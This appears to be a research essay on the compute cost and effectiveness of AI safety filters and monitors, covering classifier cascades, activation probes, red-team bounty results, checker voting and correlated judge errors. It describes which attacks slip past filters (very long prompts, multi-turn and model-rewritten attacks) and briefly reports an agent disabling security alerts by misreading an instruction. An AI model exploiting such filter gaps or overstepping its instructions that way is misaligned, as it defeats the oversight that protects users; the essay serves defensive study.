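| AttestMCP (Maloyan) | Under 0.1 milliseconds | Time | One tool call | Forbidden or altered tool calls |

The fourth column lists the denominators, which can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose two companies each use 1,000 units of compute to run their models. One runs a filter with an overhead of 23.7% on all its traffic, which adds 237 units. The other runs a monitor with an overhead of 20% on a tenth of its traffic, which adds 20 units. The first company uses about twelve times as much compute on filtering as the second uses on monitoring, although the two percentages are close. If the second company monitored all its traffic, it would use 200 units, and the percentages would be a fair guide.

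Even with the same denominator, the figures would measure the cost of different tasks. Anthropic's filters look for a narrow range of content, and a single exchange usually contains the evidence. OpenAI's monitors look for actions an agent shouldn't have taken, and whether an action was wrong may depend on instructions given hours earlier. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to include them. Recognising this mistake requires knowing what the user meant, and each message might look harmless on its own.

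*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research round-up on LessWrong, compares activation probes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's probes check the prompt and answer together for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's check only inputs for help with cyberattacks, which the round-up considers the more difficult domain. Known jailbreaks still got past every method Google DeepMind tried more than 1% of the time. If one company's probes needed less compute than the other's, an easier task might be the reason.

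The range of harms matters for a similar reason. If a developer built a separate filter for each of five kinds of harm, all with Anthropic's original overhead of 23.7%, together they would add 118.5%. One filter trained on all five would add 23.7%, provided it could learn them all without becoming larger or less accurate. The overhead of one narrow filter is therefore a poor guide to the compute needed to protect a general-purpose model against everything its developer worries about.

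The most informative comparisons are between versions of a system that do the same job for the same company. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports an overhead of about 1% for Anthropic's second-generation classifiers.

### What the companies haven't published

No absolute cost for either system is public, in dollars, GPU-hours or operations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said only that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, in remarks quoted by the blog thezvi. A developer planning its own system may be able to estimate the cost by applying a percentage to its own bill, but a percentage alone isn't enough to work out how much OpenAI or Anthropic spends on these safeguards.

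The percentages also leave out other compute that safety measures use or leave idle. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists model alignment, sandboxing and blocking safeguards alongside monitoring, and the 20% covers only monitoring. OpenAI also gives "considerable compute" to auditing agents, which search for ways to make a model misbehave before they arise in real use. And if a false alarm stops a training run on 10,000 GPUs for an hour, the company loses 10,000 GPU-hours.

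A developer can also make monitoring easier by using more compute in the main model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that models which reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor through their written reasoning. Instead of a large model that reasons briefly, a developer can run a smaller one that reasons at length and reach comparable capability, but this takes more inference compute. Because the extra compute goes into the main model, it would raise the total while making the monitor's overhead look smaller. If the main model's compute rises from 100 to 130 units and the monitor still uses 20, the overhead falls from 20% to about 15%, although total compute rises from 120 to 150 units.

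The cost figures also leave out staff time. Because of false alarms, OpenAI can't keep alerts active around the clock for every workload. Diario TI reports that only frontier training can trigger alerts to staff at any hour. Alerts from other workloads go out during working hours, except for internal Codex traffic, where OpenAI has switched them off. Adding compute to the later stages might reduce the false alarms, but how much staff time that would save is also unknown.

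The cost per caught case would be more useful than the published percentages for deciding whether a filter is worth running. It depends on how common harmful cases are, which developers rarely reveal. Suppose an exchange costs one cent to serve, the filter adds 20%, and it stops 80% of the harmful exchanges that the model would otherwise have answered. With the same 20% overhead, each catch costs $250 if one exchange in 100,000 is of this kind, and $25,000 if one in 10 million is.

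A monitor may catch no cases of the rarest harms. IT Brief UK describes an earlier OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents that reviewed tens of millions of sessions in five months. No real conversation reached its highest severity level. The cost per catch at that level is therefore undefined, and we can't tell from the zero count alone whether there was nothing to find or the monitor missed it.

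Outsiders have not confirmed the overhead figures. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks, but the findings Diario TI reports concern gaps in coverage, not compute. To check a claim like OpenAI's 20%, an auditor would need records of how much compute the monitors and the models they monitored each used.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies keep such records. Each company would log all its computing work in GPU-hours, label every entry by type, including monitoring, and publish a summary. They mainly want to verify whether companies are slowing down research on more capable models, but the same log would show how many GPU-hours monitoring uses. They estimate that, with strong auditing, the error could stay at about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.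 If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the method would be too imprecise to measure monitoring, because a company that used 3% of its compute on monitoring could report anything from zero to 9% without an auditor being able to prove it wrong.

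## How did filters become cheaper and harder to beat at once?

Anthropic's second-generation classifiers use about 3.5% as much compute as the first generation, and red-teamers found serious weaknesses in them less often. Cunningham and colleagues developed the new system in three steps and had people attack a complete version after each one. The first step raised compute by 50%, and the next two together cut it by a factor of more than 40.

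In each round, participants tried to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The top reward was $25,000 to $35,000. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The first row of the table shows a rebuilt version of the first-generation system.

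| System | Compute (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

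The production system refuses slightly more real traffic than the two before it. Anthropic reports that its refusal rate is 87% lower than the original classifiers' rate of 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Compared with the rebuilt first generation, refusals fell by about a third.

### Reading the answer together with the question

In the first generation, the output filter had no access to the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input and output filters with a single exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then, with the prompt still in its context, scores the answer in batches of tokens while the model writes it. The old input filter, built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 3.5, worked well in this new role without special training for it. Compute rose by 50% because Haiku now also processed the answers, which a smaller model had done before.

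The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell by more than half. Four strategies got the first generation to answer all eight questions, after what the red-teamers estimated was an average of 27 hours' work. Only one strategy got the exchange classifier to do so, and it took 100 hours. The team had set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so the gain didn't come from a stricter threshold.

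Two vulnerabilities are weak evidence, though. If the two systems were equally hard to beat, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce that large a difference from the first generation only about 4% of the time. But this calculation assumes that every query was an independent attempt by the same kind of attacker, and the team changed the rewards and half of the questions between rounds. The newer systems are very probably no easier to beat than the first generation, but it's uncertain how much harder they are.

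### What a second stage saves

The exchange classifier used as much compute per token on a pancake recipe as on a suspicious chemistry question. A cascade avoids this by running a larger classifier only on what a smaller one flags. The average compute per exchange is

c₁ + p × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the compute that the two stages need for one exchange, and p is the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on.

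In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage needed about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Setting the second stage's compute, c₂, to 1 gives an average total of 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, although its model is much smaller. The cascade should need about 43% of the compute required to run the larger classifier on everything, a 2.3-fold reduction.

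The whole system needed 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Most of this reduction came from moving to a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and making the serving software more efficient. With these changes, the second-stage classifier would have cut compute by a factor of 3 on its own. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the two-stage design, somewhat less than the simple sum predicts.

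A cascade also allows more false positives in the first stage. If every flag led to a refusal, a 10% false-positive rate would make the chatbot unusable. Here a flag only triggers a second check, and the system refused 0.036% of real traffic, or about one in 280 of the exchanges that reached the second stage. The team could therefore use a weaker model for the first stage and set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their earlier red-team examples.

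The bounty programme found no strategy that made this cascade answer all eight questions in enough detail. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks against the same cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The table's figure of 8.8 vulnerabilities per million queries therefore applies only to the bounty participants.

### A first stage that is almost free

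The cascade's first stage used a third of the larger classifier's compute (c₁ = 1/3), so the cascade would have used at least that much even if it had passed nothing to the second stage. The next step was to replace the first stage with an activation probe, which makes c₁ close to zero.

A probe can run on so little compute because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed to choose the next token. A separate classifier has to compute its own activations from the same text, which accounts for nearly all the compute it uses.

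Training finds the weights that turn these activations into a score. The team ran labelled exchanges through Claude Sonnet 4, collected the activations from every layer, and adjusted the weights until the scores matched the labels. But each label covers a whole exchange, and a streaming filter needs a score after every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous later. One of the paragraph's two labels would be "harmful", so ordinary training would push the probe towards scoring it at 50%.

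Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by changing how much each position counts in training. They average the raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, which stops one odd token from triggering a block. They then weight the error at each position by e^z, where z is the averaged score there, divided by the sum of e^z over all positions. If three positions score −4, −4 and 2, the third gets 99.5% of the weight. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore hardly affects the training. In a harmless exchange, most of the weight falls on the highest-scoring position, where a false alarm is most likely.

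The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. About 1.4% of the attacks got past it. The probe did better than the cascade's old first stage and almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier when all three were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Using fewer layers made the probe worse. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, which matters less when a flag only leads to a second check.

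Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone. It also worked better than averaging two separate text classifiers, which takes more compute. The two text classifiers ranked the attacks more alike than the probe and Haiku did, so the probe was more likely to catch what Haiku missed. (The team chose the mixing weights on the test data, which flatters the result a little, but equal weights did nearly as well.)

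In the production system, the probe scores every exchange and passes 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The verdict on those exchanges is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. With c₁ near zero, the sum is 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, compared with 0.433 for the earlier cascade. This is a 7.9-fold reduction, close to the roughly 8-fold reduction the paper reports.

The probe also changes which improvements are worth making. Halving the share of traffic passed to the second stage would have cut the old cascade's compute by only 12% (from 0.433 to 0.383), but it would cut the new system's by half. A second stage that used ten times as much compute would have taken the old cascade to 1.33. It would bring the new system to 0.55, which is still less than running today's Haiku classifier on everything. A developer whose first stage uses almost no compute can therefore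 check suspicious cases much more carefully.

Anthropic puts the production system's overhead at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This fits the other figures, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%. But the percentage depends on the model being guarded, and Opus is one of Anthropic's large models. If a smaller model needed a fifth as much compute per token, the same second stage would add about 5%.

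Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours' work. Nobody found a strategy that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. This is the best result of the four, but it comes from the fewest queries. Cunningham and colleagues also report that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes created effective jailbreaks during development. A larger classifier wouldn't have prevented those jailbreaks.

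### Probes at Google DeepMind and elsewhere

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describes the research behind them. These requests are hard to detect because a security engineer testing a company's own network asks many of the same questions as an attacker.

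The simplest probe Kramár and colleagues tested scored each token of a prompt and averaged the scores. It missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, mostly because of the averaging. If 200 attack tokens score 10 each and the 900,000 tokens of ordinary code around them score −1 each, the average is about −0.998, barely above the −1 that the code would score alone. Training on long prompts would have helped, but it required 22 times as much compute. They instead changed how the probe combines its scores. The design they selected calculates a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest one, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute an attack's score.

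The table shows the share of attacks that three of their filters missed. The last column is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to act as a classifier.

| Attacks | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
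| Rewritten by a model to avoid detection | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The two probes cost almost exactly the same to run. Nearly all the improvement from the first column to the second came from a better design, which the developer pays for once. (The team also had an AI system generate and test about 2,500 probe designs. Its best ones did about as well as the probe in the table.)

The selected probe uses less than a ten-thousandth as much compute as Flash. Kramár and colleagues call the two comparably accurate, based on a combined error score that weights false positives for ordinary users ten times as heavily as misses. The probe's error on that score was 2.6%, and Flash's was 2.0%. But the probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, compared with 0.3% for Flash. It also missed twice as many of the rewritten attacks and the attacks spread over several turns, so a developer worried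 mainly about persistent attackers would not consider the two equivalent.

Combining the probe with Flash worked best. The probe passes prompts with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones to Flash. This gave a lower combined error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars are wide enough that the ranking could be wrong. Sending more prompts to Flash beyond a certain point made the results worse. Unlike Anthropic's first stage, the probe can block a request on its own, which saves compute but makes some of its false positives final.

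Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared probes with filters that read text, using responses from a model with 32 billion parameters. The best text filter, which has 4 billion parameters, had a 99.6% chance of scoring a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The chance was 98.2% for the best probe and 97.1% for another probe. The text filter needed about 760,000 times as much additional compute as the 97.1% probe.

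A difference of a percentage point or two can mean many more false alarms. At one pair of thresholds, a probe and a text filter each caught 92.8% of the harmful responses, but the probe flagged 6.8% of the harmless ones and the text filter 0.2%, about 34 times fewer. That favours using the probe as a first stage instead of letting it refuse requests by itself. On a different task, where the filters had to raise an alarm while the model was still writing, the same probe gave fewer false alarms than the best text filter but caught slightly less.

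The saving also disappears if the probe can't use the main model's activations. A company that rents a model through another company's servers usually gets only text, so it would need to run that text through the 32-billion-parameter model again, using about eight times the compute of the 4-billion-parameter filter. Guan and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapted to the filter, so their comparison applies only to ordinary harmful responses and fixed attacks.

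A probe can itself use more compute on difficult inputs. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that start with an ordinary probe. If the probability of harm is close to 0 or 1, the classifier stops. Otherwise it adds a term for how pairs of activations occur together, then one for groups of three, and so on up to five, checking after each term whether it can stop. Training fixes the weights of each term before adding the next, so the shorter versions still work as classifiers.

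Each extra term has about 64 times as many weights as the ordinary probe. But evaluation stops early for most prompts, so the average prompt needs only slightly more compute than the ordinary probe, and accuracy is close to that of the full version. On a test set of harmful and harmless prompts, using all five terms raised accuracy scores by only 0.04 to 1.35 points out of 100, depending on the model. Oldfield and colleagues note that adding terms often fails to improve the results steadily, so extra compute sometimes brought no improvement.

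### Cases that the first stage misses

A cascade's main weakness is that the second stage never reads what the first stage judges harmless, and the formula for the cascade's compute doesn't include this. The developer can lower the first stage's threshold to reduce its misses, but this also sends more harmless traffic to the second stage. If halving the misses meant sending 22% of all traffic to the second stage instead of 5.5%, the compute for a cascade whose first stage adds no compute would quadruple.

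Majhi and colleagues' word-counting classifiers did very well on attacks from familiar sources. They were measured by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of blocks that were correct, where 1 is perfect. The best classifier scored 0.968, and a language model with 2 billion parameters scored 0.974 at about five times the cost. On this evidence alone, the language model would be a waste of money for most services.

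They then trained the classifiers on four collections of attacks and tested them on five others. All the word-counting classifiers scored below 0.43. An unfamiliar attack often contains few of the words that the classifiers learned to associate with danger, so they confidently rate it harmless. In the cascade, the first stage labelled 2,307 of 3,196 attacks (72%) harmless, mostly with too much confidence to trigger a second check.

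The second stage was a small neural network with 130 million parameters. Working alone, it caught 97.5% of the unfamiliar attacks. In the cascade it received only a fifth of the prompts and recovered 397 of the attacks that the first stage had labelled harmless, which left about 60% of all the attacks undetected. The cascade cost about half as much as running the neural network on everything, and it lost more than half of the protection. (F1 scores are misleading on this test, because 97% of the prompts were attacks and a filter that blocked everything would have scored 0.985.)

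Small filters can handle unusual input better than large ones. In tests by Majhi and colleagues, what a filter had learned to recognise mattered more than its size. When they disguised familiar attacks with misspellings and invisible characters, their best word-counting classifier scored 0.948 and the 2-billion-parameter model only 0.687. The larger model also caught just two thirds of the attacks from unfamiliar sources, far fewer than the small neural network, which took half as much compute to run.

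A cascade depends on its first stage being uncertain about the attacks it gets wrong. A probe has an advantage over word counts here because the main model's activations reflect a text's meaning as well as its words. But the simple Gemini probe also used a capable model's activations, and it missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. It would have been a very poor first stage for those prompts, and tests on short ones wouldn't have revealed the problem.

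### A lower curve can still be steep

Between Anthropic's first-generation filter and its production system, the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell by a factor of about 3.7 while compute fell by a factor of almost 29. Both could not have fallen if the trade-off between compute and misses were fixed, so these results rule out one simple version of the claim that safety must take more and more compute.

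The team kept changing the filter's design, and each new design needed less compute for the same protection. We can't tell from this how quickly any one design's compute needs rise with stronger protection, because the red-teamers attacked each design at only one compute budget.

The step from the first generation to the exchange classifier comes closest to showing the slope. Compute rose by 50%, and the vulnerability rate fell by a factor of 2.1. Taken at face value, these numbers fit a power curve with k ≈ 0.54, on which each nine multiplies compute by about 3.5. But the design also changed in that step, and an estimate based on two vulnerabilities could easily be far off. The rate also counts successful strategies per query by bounty hunters, which isn't a miss rate.

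How much a lower curve helps depends on its shape. On a power curve, a 40-fold saving lets a developer add 1.6 nines with k = 1, or 3.2 with k = 1/2, before compute returns to its original level. Each further nine still multiplies compute by the same factor as before. On a logarithmic curve, every further nine takes one-fortieth of the compute it used to. At an error floor, the saving brings no improvement unless the new design also catches cases that the old one couldn't.

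General progress in language models also lowers the curve, even without work on filters. For *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running models on science, mathematics and programming tests from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Part of that decline came from cheaper hardware and competition, which don't reduce the number of operations a filter needs. To exclude these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, whose prices should stay close to cost, and then adjusted for falling hardware prices. Prices still fell by a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. That figure is uncertain, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same group's estimate of 3.22, with a 90% interval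 from 1.54 to 6.75.

If a filter of constant quality needed a third as many operations each year, and the model it guards stayed the same, an overhead of 20% would fall to about 2% in two years. On a power curve with k = 1, the saved compute would be enough to add roughly one nine every two years. Filters may not improve that fast, because most are small models, and prices fell much more slowly for weaker models. The yearly factor was 1.7 for the lowest-scoring group on the science test and 31 for the highest.

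The models being guarded also change. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they are larger and reason for longer. This makes the overhead of an unchanged filter even smaller relative to the cost of running the model. But a filter that was good enough for last year's model may fail to recognise harm in the more sophisticated answers of a newer one, in which case the developer has to spend some of the savings on a better filter.

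## How fast do misses fall as more checking is bought?

A developer can do more checking by running a filter several times, adding other filters or training a larger one. How fast misses fall depends mostly on whether the extra checks catch what the earlier ones missed.

### Checks that fail independently

Suppose each check misses 10% of harmful cases, and no check's mistakes have anything to do with another's. A harmful case gets through only if every check misses it. Two checks miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Six miss one in a million, and twelve miss one in 10^12. If each check has a miss rate of m, then n checks let through m^n of the harmful cases, so reaching a miss rate of ε takes

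n = log(1/ε) ÷ log(1/m)

checks. This is the logarithmic curve. Going from one miss in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the compute.

This calculation leaves out false positives. If any one of the six checks can block an exchange, and each wrongly flags 10% of harmless exchanges, together they block 47% of harmless traffic. Requiring a majority vote to block avoids this. With 23 independent checks that each miss 10% of harmful cases and flag 10% of harmless ones, a majority vote brings both error rates below one in a million. Each further tenfold cut in both rates takes between four and five extra checks, compared with one for a tenfold cut in misses when any check can block. The number of checks still grows only logarithmically as the target error rate falls.

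### Cases that fool every check

Now suppose that 0.1% of harmful cases fool every check, perhaps because they use a cipher that none of the filters can decode. The checks still miss 10% of the other cases independently. Together, n checks miss

0.1% + 99.9% × 0.1^n

of harmful cases. Three checks miss 0.2%, and half of that already comes from the shared blind spot. Six checks miss just over 0.1%, and so do a thousand. The error floor is 1 in 1,000.

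If a filter always gives identical text the same score, running it again catches nothing new, so repeated runs can't lower the miss rate below that of a single run.

### Cases that differ in difficulty

Real cases probably lie between these extremes. Let q be the chance that one check misses a particular case. For a blunt request for nerve gas, q may be close to 0, and for a skilfully disguised one it may be close to 1. The chance that n checks all miss a given case is q^n. If the values of q cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, the average over all cases is

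∫₀¹ q^n dq = 1/(n + 1)

One check misses half of the cases, nine checks miss a tenth, and reducing misses to one in a million takes 999,999 checks. On this curve, the power curve with k = 1, each tenfold cut in the miss rate takes about ten times as much compute.

Misses fall slowly because the early checks catch the easy cases and leave the hard ones. The second check misses two thirds of what got past the first, and by the hundredth check, 99% of what got past the previous 99 is missed again.

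An even spread is a pessimistic assumption, since it means a single check misses half of all harmful cases. The curve can be just as steep when a single check works well. Suppose most cases are easy and a few are very hard, with the number of cases that a check misses with probability q proportional to q^(−8/9). One check then misses 10% of cases, as in the first example, and n checks miss 1/(1 + 9n).

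| Checks | Independent mistakes | 0.1% of cases fool every check | Difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 12 | 0.0000000001% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Checks needed for 1 in a million | 6 | out of reach | 111,111 |

All three columns start at about 10%, so a developer who has measured one filter on its own can't tell which column applies.

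How fast misses fall depends on the hardest cases. Let q be the chance that a single check misses a given case. If q never exceeds 0.9, misses eventually fall exponentially, and each tenfold cut takes at most 22 more checks. If cases exist at every difficulty but thin out steadily as q approaches 1, misses after n checks fall as 1/n², and reaching one in a million takes about 1,400 checks. If cases pile up near q = 1, misses may fall only as 1/√n, so each tenfold cut requires 100 times as many checks as the one before.

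### A vote on every answer

A language model can give different verdicts on the same text because it picks its words partly at random. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) uses this randomness to give each check another chance to catch a bad answer. A generator model writes an answer, then n copies of a checker model judge it separately and vote. If enough of them approve, say four out of six, the user receives the answer. Otherwise, the generator writes a new one and the checkers vote again.

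The average cost of a delivered answer, compared with writing one answer without checks, is

(1 + n × r) ÷ a

where r is the cost of one check relative to writing one answer, and a is the share of answers that win the vote. A strict vote therefore costs more in two ways, since it takes more checkers and rejects more answers.

Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate falls exponentially as the filter uses more compute, provided that the answer checkers approve most often, out of all those the generator could write, is safe. For example, if checkers approve the best safe answer 90% of the time and no unsafe answer more than 60% of the time, the developer can require 80% approval. As the number of checkers grows, each answer's share of approving votes settles near its approval rate, so the safe answer nearly always passes and the unsafe ones almost never do.

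If checkers approve one unsafe answer 95% of the time, that answer passes an 80% threshold however many of them vote, so adding checkers can't reduce the error rate below a certain level. Raising the threshold to 93% makes things worse, because with enough checkers the vote then rejects every safe answer and passes only the unsafe one.

The condition may be easy to meet for an obviously dangerous request, because the generator can always refuse and checkers that look only for danger will approve almost any refusal. But they would also approve refusals of harmless requests, and a very strict vote could push the system towards refusing everything. To prevent that, the checkers also have to judge whether the answer is helpful.

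Watts and Sokol tested the method on two tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem whose answer is 7, and a scripted user then insisted that it was 5. The model ended up with a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. In the second, an attack prompt got a customer-service chatbot running on GPT-3.5 to reveal a secret password in 11 of 50 trials. With six checkers, four of which had to approve an answer, wrong answers to the maths problem fell from 62% to 15.6%, using 6.6 times as much compute as an unchecked answer. Password leaks fell from 22% to 3.2%. The 15.6% and 3.2% rates were each measured over 1,000 accepted answers.

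Watts and Sokol's estimates for lower failure rates depend heavily on whether bad answers differ in how well they persuade the checkers. If all wrong answers to the maths problem had the same approval rate, each tenfold cut in failures would add 3.84 times the compute of an unchecked answer. With a separate approval rate for each answer, the figure rises to 9.91. For the password task it rises from about 3.5 to 13.4. Both estimates still give a logarithmic curve. The more cautious one puts the compute needed for a failure rate of one in a trillion at 109 times that of an unchecked answer on the maths task and 160 times on the password task.

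Those trillion-to-one figures are more than ten orders of magnitude beyond anything the tests measured. The estimates also rely on a small sample of bad answers, only 11 in the password task, and the most persuasive one sets the slope at low failure rates. Suppose one leak in 1,000 had a wording that checkers rated above any refusal. A sample of 11 would include no such leak about 99% of the time, and the real failure rate would have a floor that the estimate didn't show. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee their condition when the number of possible answers is so large. They also tested only one prompt per task, but a public service would need the condition to hold for every prompt it receives.

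### Models that make the same mistakes

The evidence is discouraging on whether combining checkers from several companies, whose blind spots could differ, would reduce misses further. Most of it comes from models that grade answers or take tests.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. The paper summarises the overlap with a formula from survey statistics:

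effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges provided as much evidence as 2.18 independent ones. The formula never gives more than 1/ρ, or about 2.6, however many judges of this kind a developer adds.

Other panels did only slightly better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones overall, and to 2.89 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training models to avoid harmful answers. Mixing models helped a little. Error correlations averaged 0.24 between different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between two copies of one judge that differed only in their training random seed.

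The models a developer would most like to combine may be the ones whose errors overlap the most. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. Adding a different type of judge doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models built to make decisions. Even at high effort, the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the cheaper models, and combining the two types in a cascade brought only small gains.

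Majority voting can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the models that were right. A filter that blocked whenever any of the 15 raised a flag would act on correct flags that a majority vote could override, but it would also act on every false alarm.

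The correlation between two checks doesn't determine the cost curve by itself. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof that correlations between pairs of judges don't determine how often all the judges are wrong together. In each of the table's three hypothetical sets of harmful cases, one check misses half of the cases and two checks together miss a third, so the correlation between any two checks is the same in all three sets.

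| Harmful cases | 1 check | 2 checks | 10 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each check misses 79% of one half and 21% of the other | 50% | 33% | 4.7% | under 1 in a billion |
| Difficulty covers the whole range evenly | 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| A quarter fool every check, and each check misses a third of the rest | 50% | 33% | 25% | 25% |

The first row eventually follows a logarithmic curve, the second a power curve, and the third reaches a floor. To tell the three apart, a developer has to run many checks on the same cases and count how often all the checks fail.

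The nine-judge study did that on a small scale, and its results fit a power curve well. If each judge errs on about a third of the items, and difficulty follows a beta distribution that matches the measured correlation, all nine judges should be wrong on 5.0% of items and right on 28%. The study found 5.1% and 29%. On that curve, k is close to 1, and it would take about 400 judges to reduce the share of items they all get wrong to 1 in 1,000. The fit is rough, and nine judges are too few to rule out the possibility that this share levels off at a few percent.

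Watts and Sokol's condition would probably fail on some of the items that fooled all nine judges, because more similar models would add votes for the wrong answer. Safety filters may face fewer such items, since a recipe for nerve gas is easier to recognise than a subtle error in a graded answer. Filters may also gain more from reading different inputs than from using different models. Anthropic caught more attacks by pairing an activation probe with a text classifier than by pairing two text classifiers.

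### Scaling laws for probes

Larger models and more training data also improve filters, steadily enough that researchers have fitted formulas to the gains. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained activation probes on 20 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. Their six tasks include spotting false statements, harmful requests and jailbreaks. The examples come in pairs that differ by a few words, such as a question about which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes and the same question about "stage money" notes. This makes them much harder to classify than ordinary traffic.

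They measure a probe's error, E, as the chance that it gives a random harmless example a higher score than a random harmful one. Guessing gives 0.5. With plenty of labels, the error follows

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

where N is the size of the monitored model in billions of parameters, and A and α are constants that depend on the task and the model family. With only D labels, the error is higher:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B ÷ (B + D√N)

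For false statements and one family of models, A is 0.15, α is 0.22 and B is 3,400. The formula gives a 7-billion-parameter model an error of about 0.14 with 10,000 labels and 0.10 with 100,000. A million labels hardly reduce it further, because the error is already close to E(N), the lowest a model of this size can reach. Wu and Wei fitted the formulas to smaller models and predicted the error for the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

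Error falls slowly as models grow. The exponent α measures how fast it falls. If α is 0.5, error falls with the square root of model size, so a tenfold cut takes a model 100 times as large. In the model family that Wu and Wei studied most closely, α ranged from 0.16 for policy violations to 0.41 for harmful requests. A tenfold cut in error takes a model about 270 times as large for harmful requests, and about 68,000 times as large for jailbreaks, where α is 0.21.

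N is the size of the main model, so these numbers don't measure the filter's overhead. No developer would build a model 270 times larger just to improve its probe. But a developer that builds a larger model for other reasons also gets a better probe, which still takes very little compute to run.

With enough labels, using more compute in the probe brought almost no improvement on large models. On the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models, Wu and Wei compared a probe that reads one layer at the last token with one that reads every layer at every token and has 64 to 80 times as many weights. With a million labels, the larger probe lowered the error on false statements by less than 0.005. Replacing the simple weighted sum with a small neural network didn't help on average.

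Wu and Wei also tested for an error floor that neither larger models nor more labels could remove, by fitting two other formulas that include the floor as a constant. The constant came out at zero on five of the six tasks and at no more than 0.002 on the sixth. This is evidence against a large floor, but it is little evidence about a small one. By the fitted formula, a probe on the largest model still has an error of about 0.01 on harmful requests and 0.07 on jailbreaks, so the fits would not reveal a floor of 1 in 10,000.

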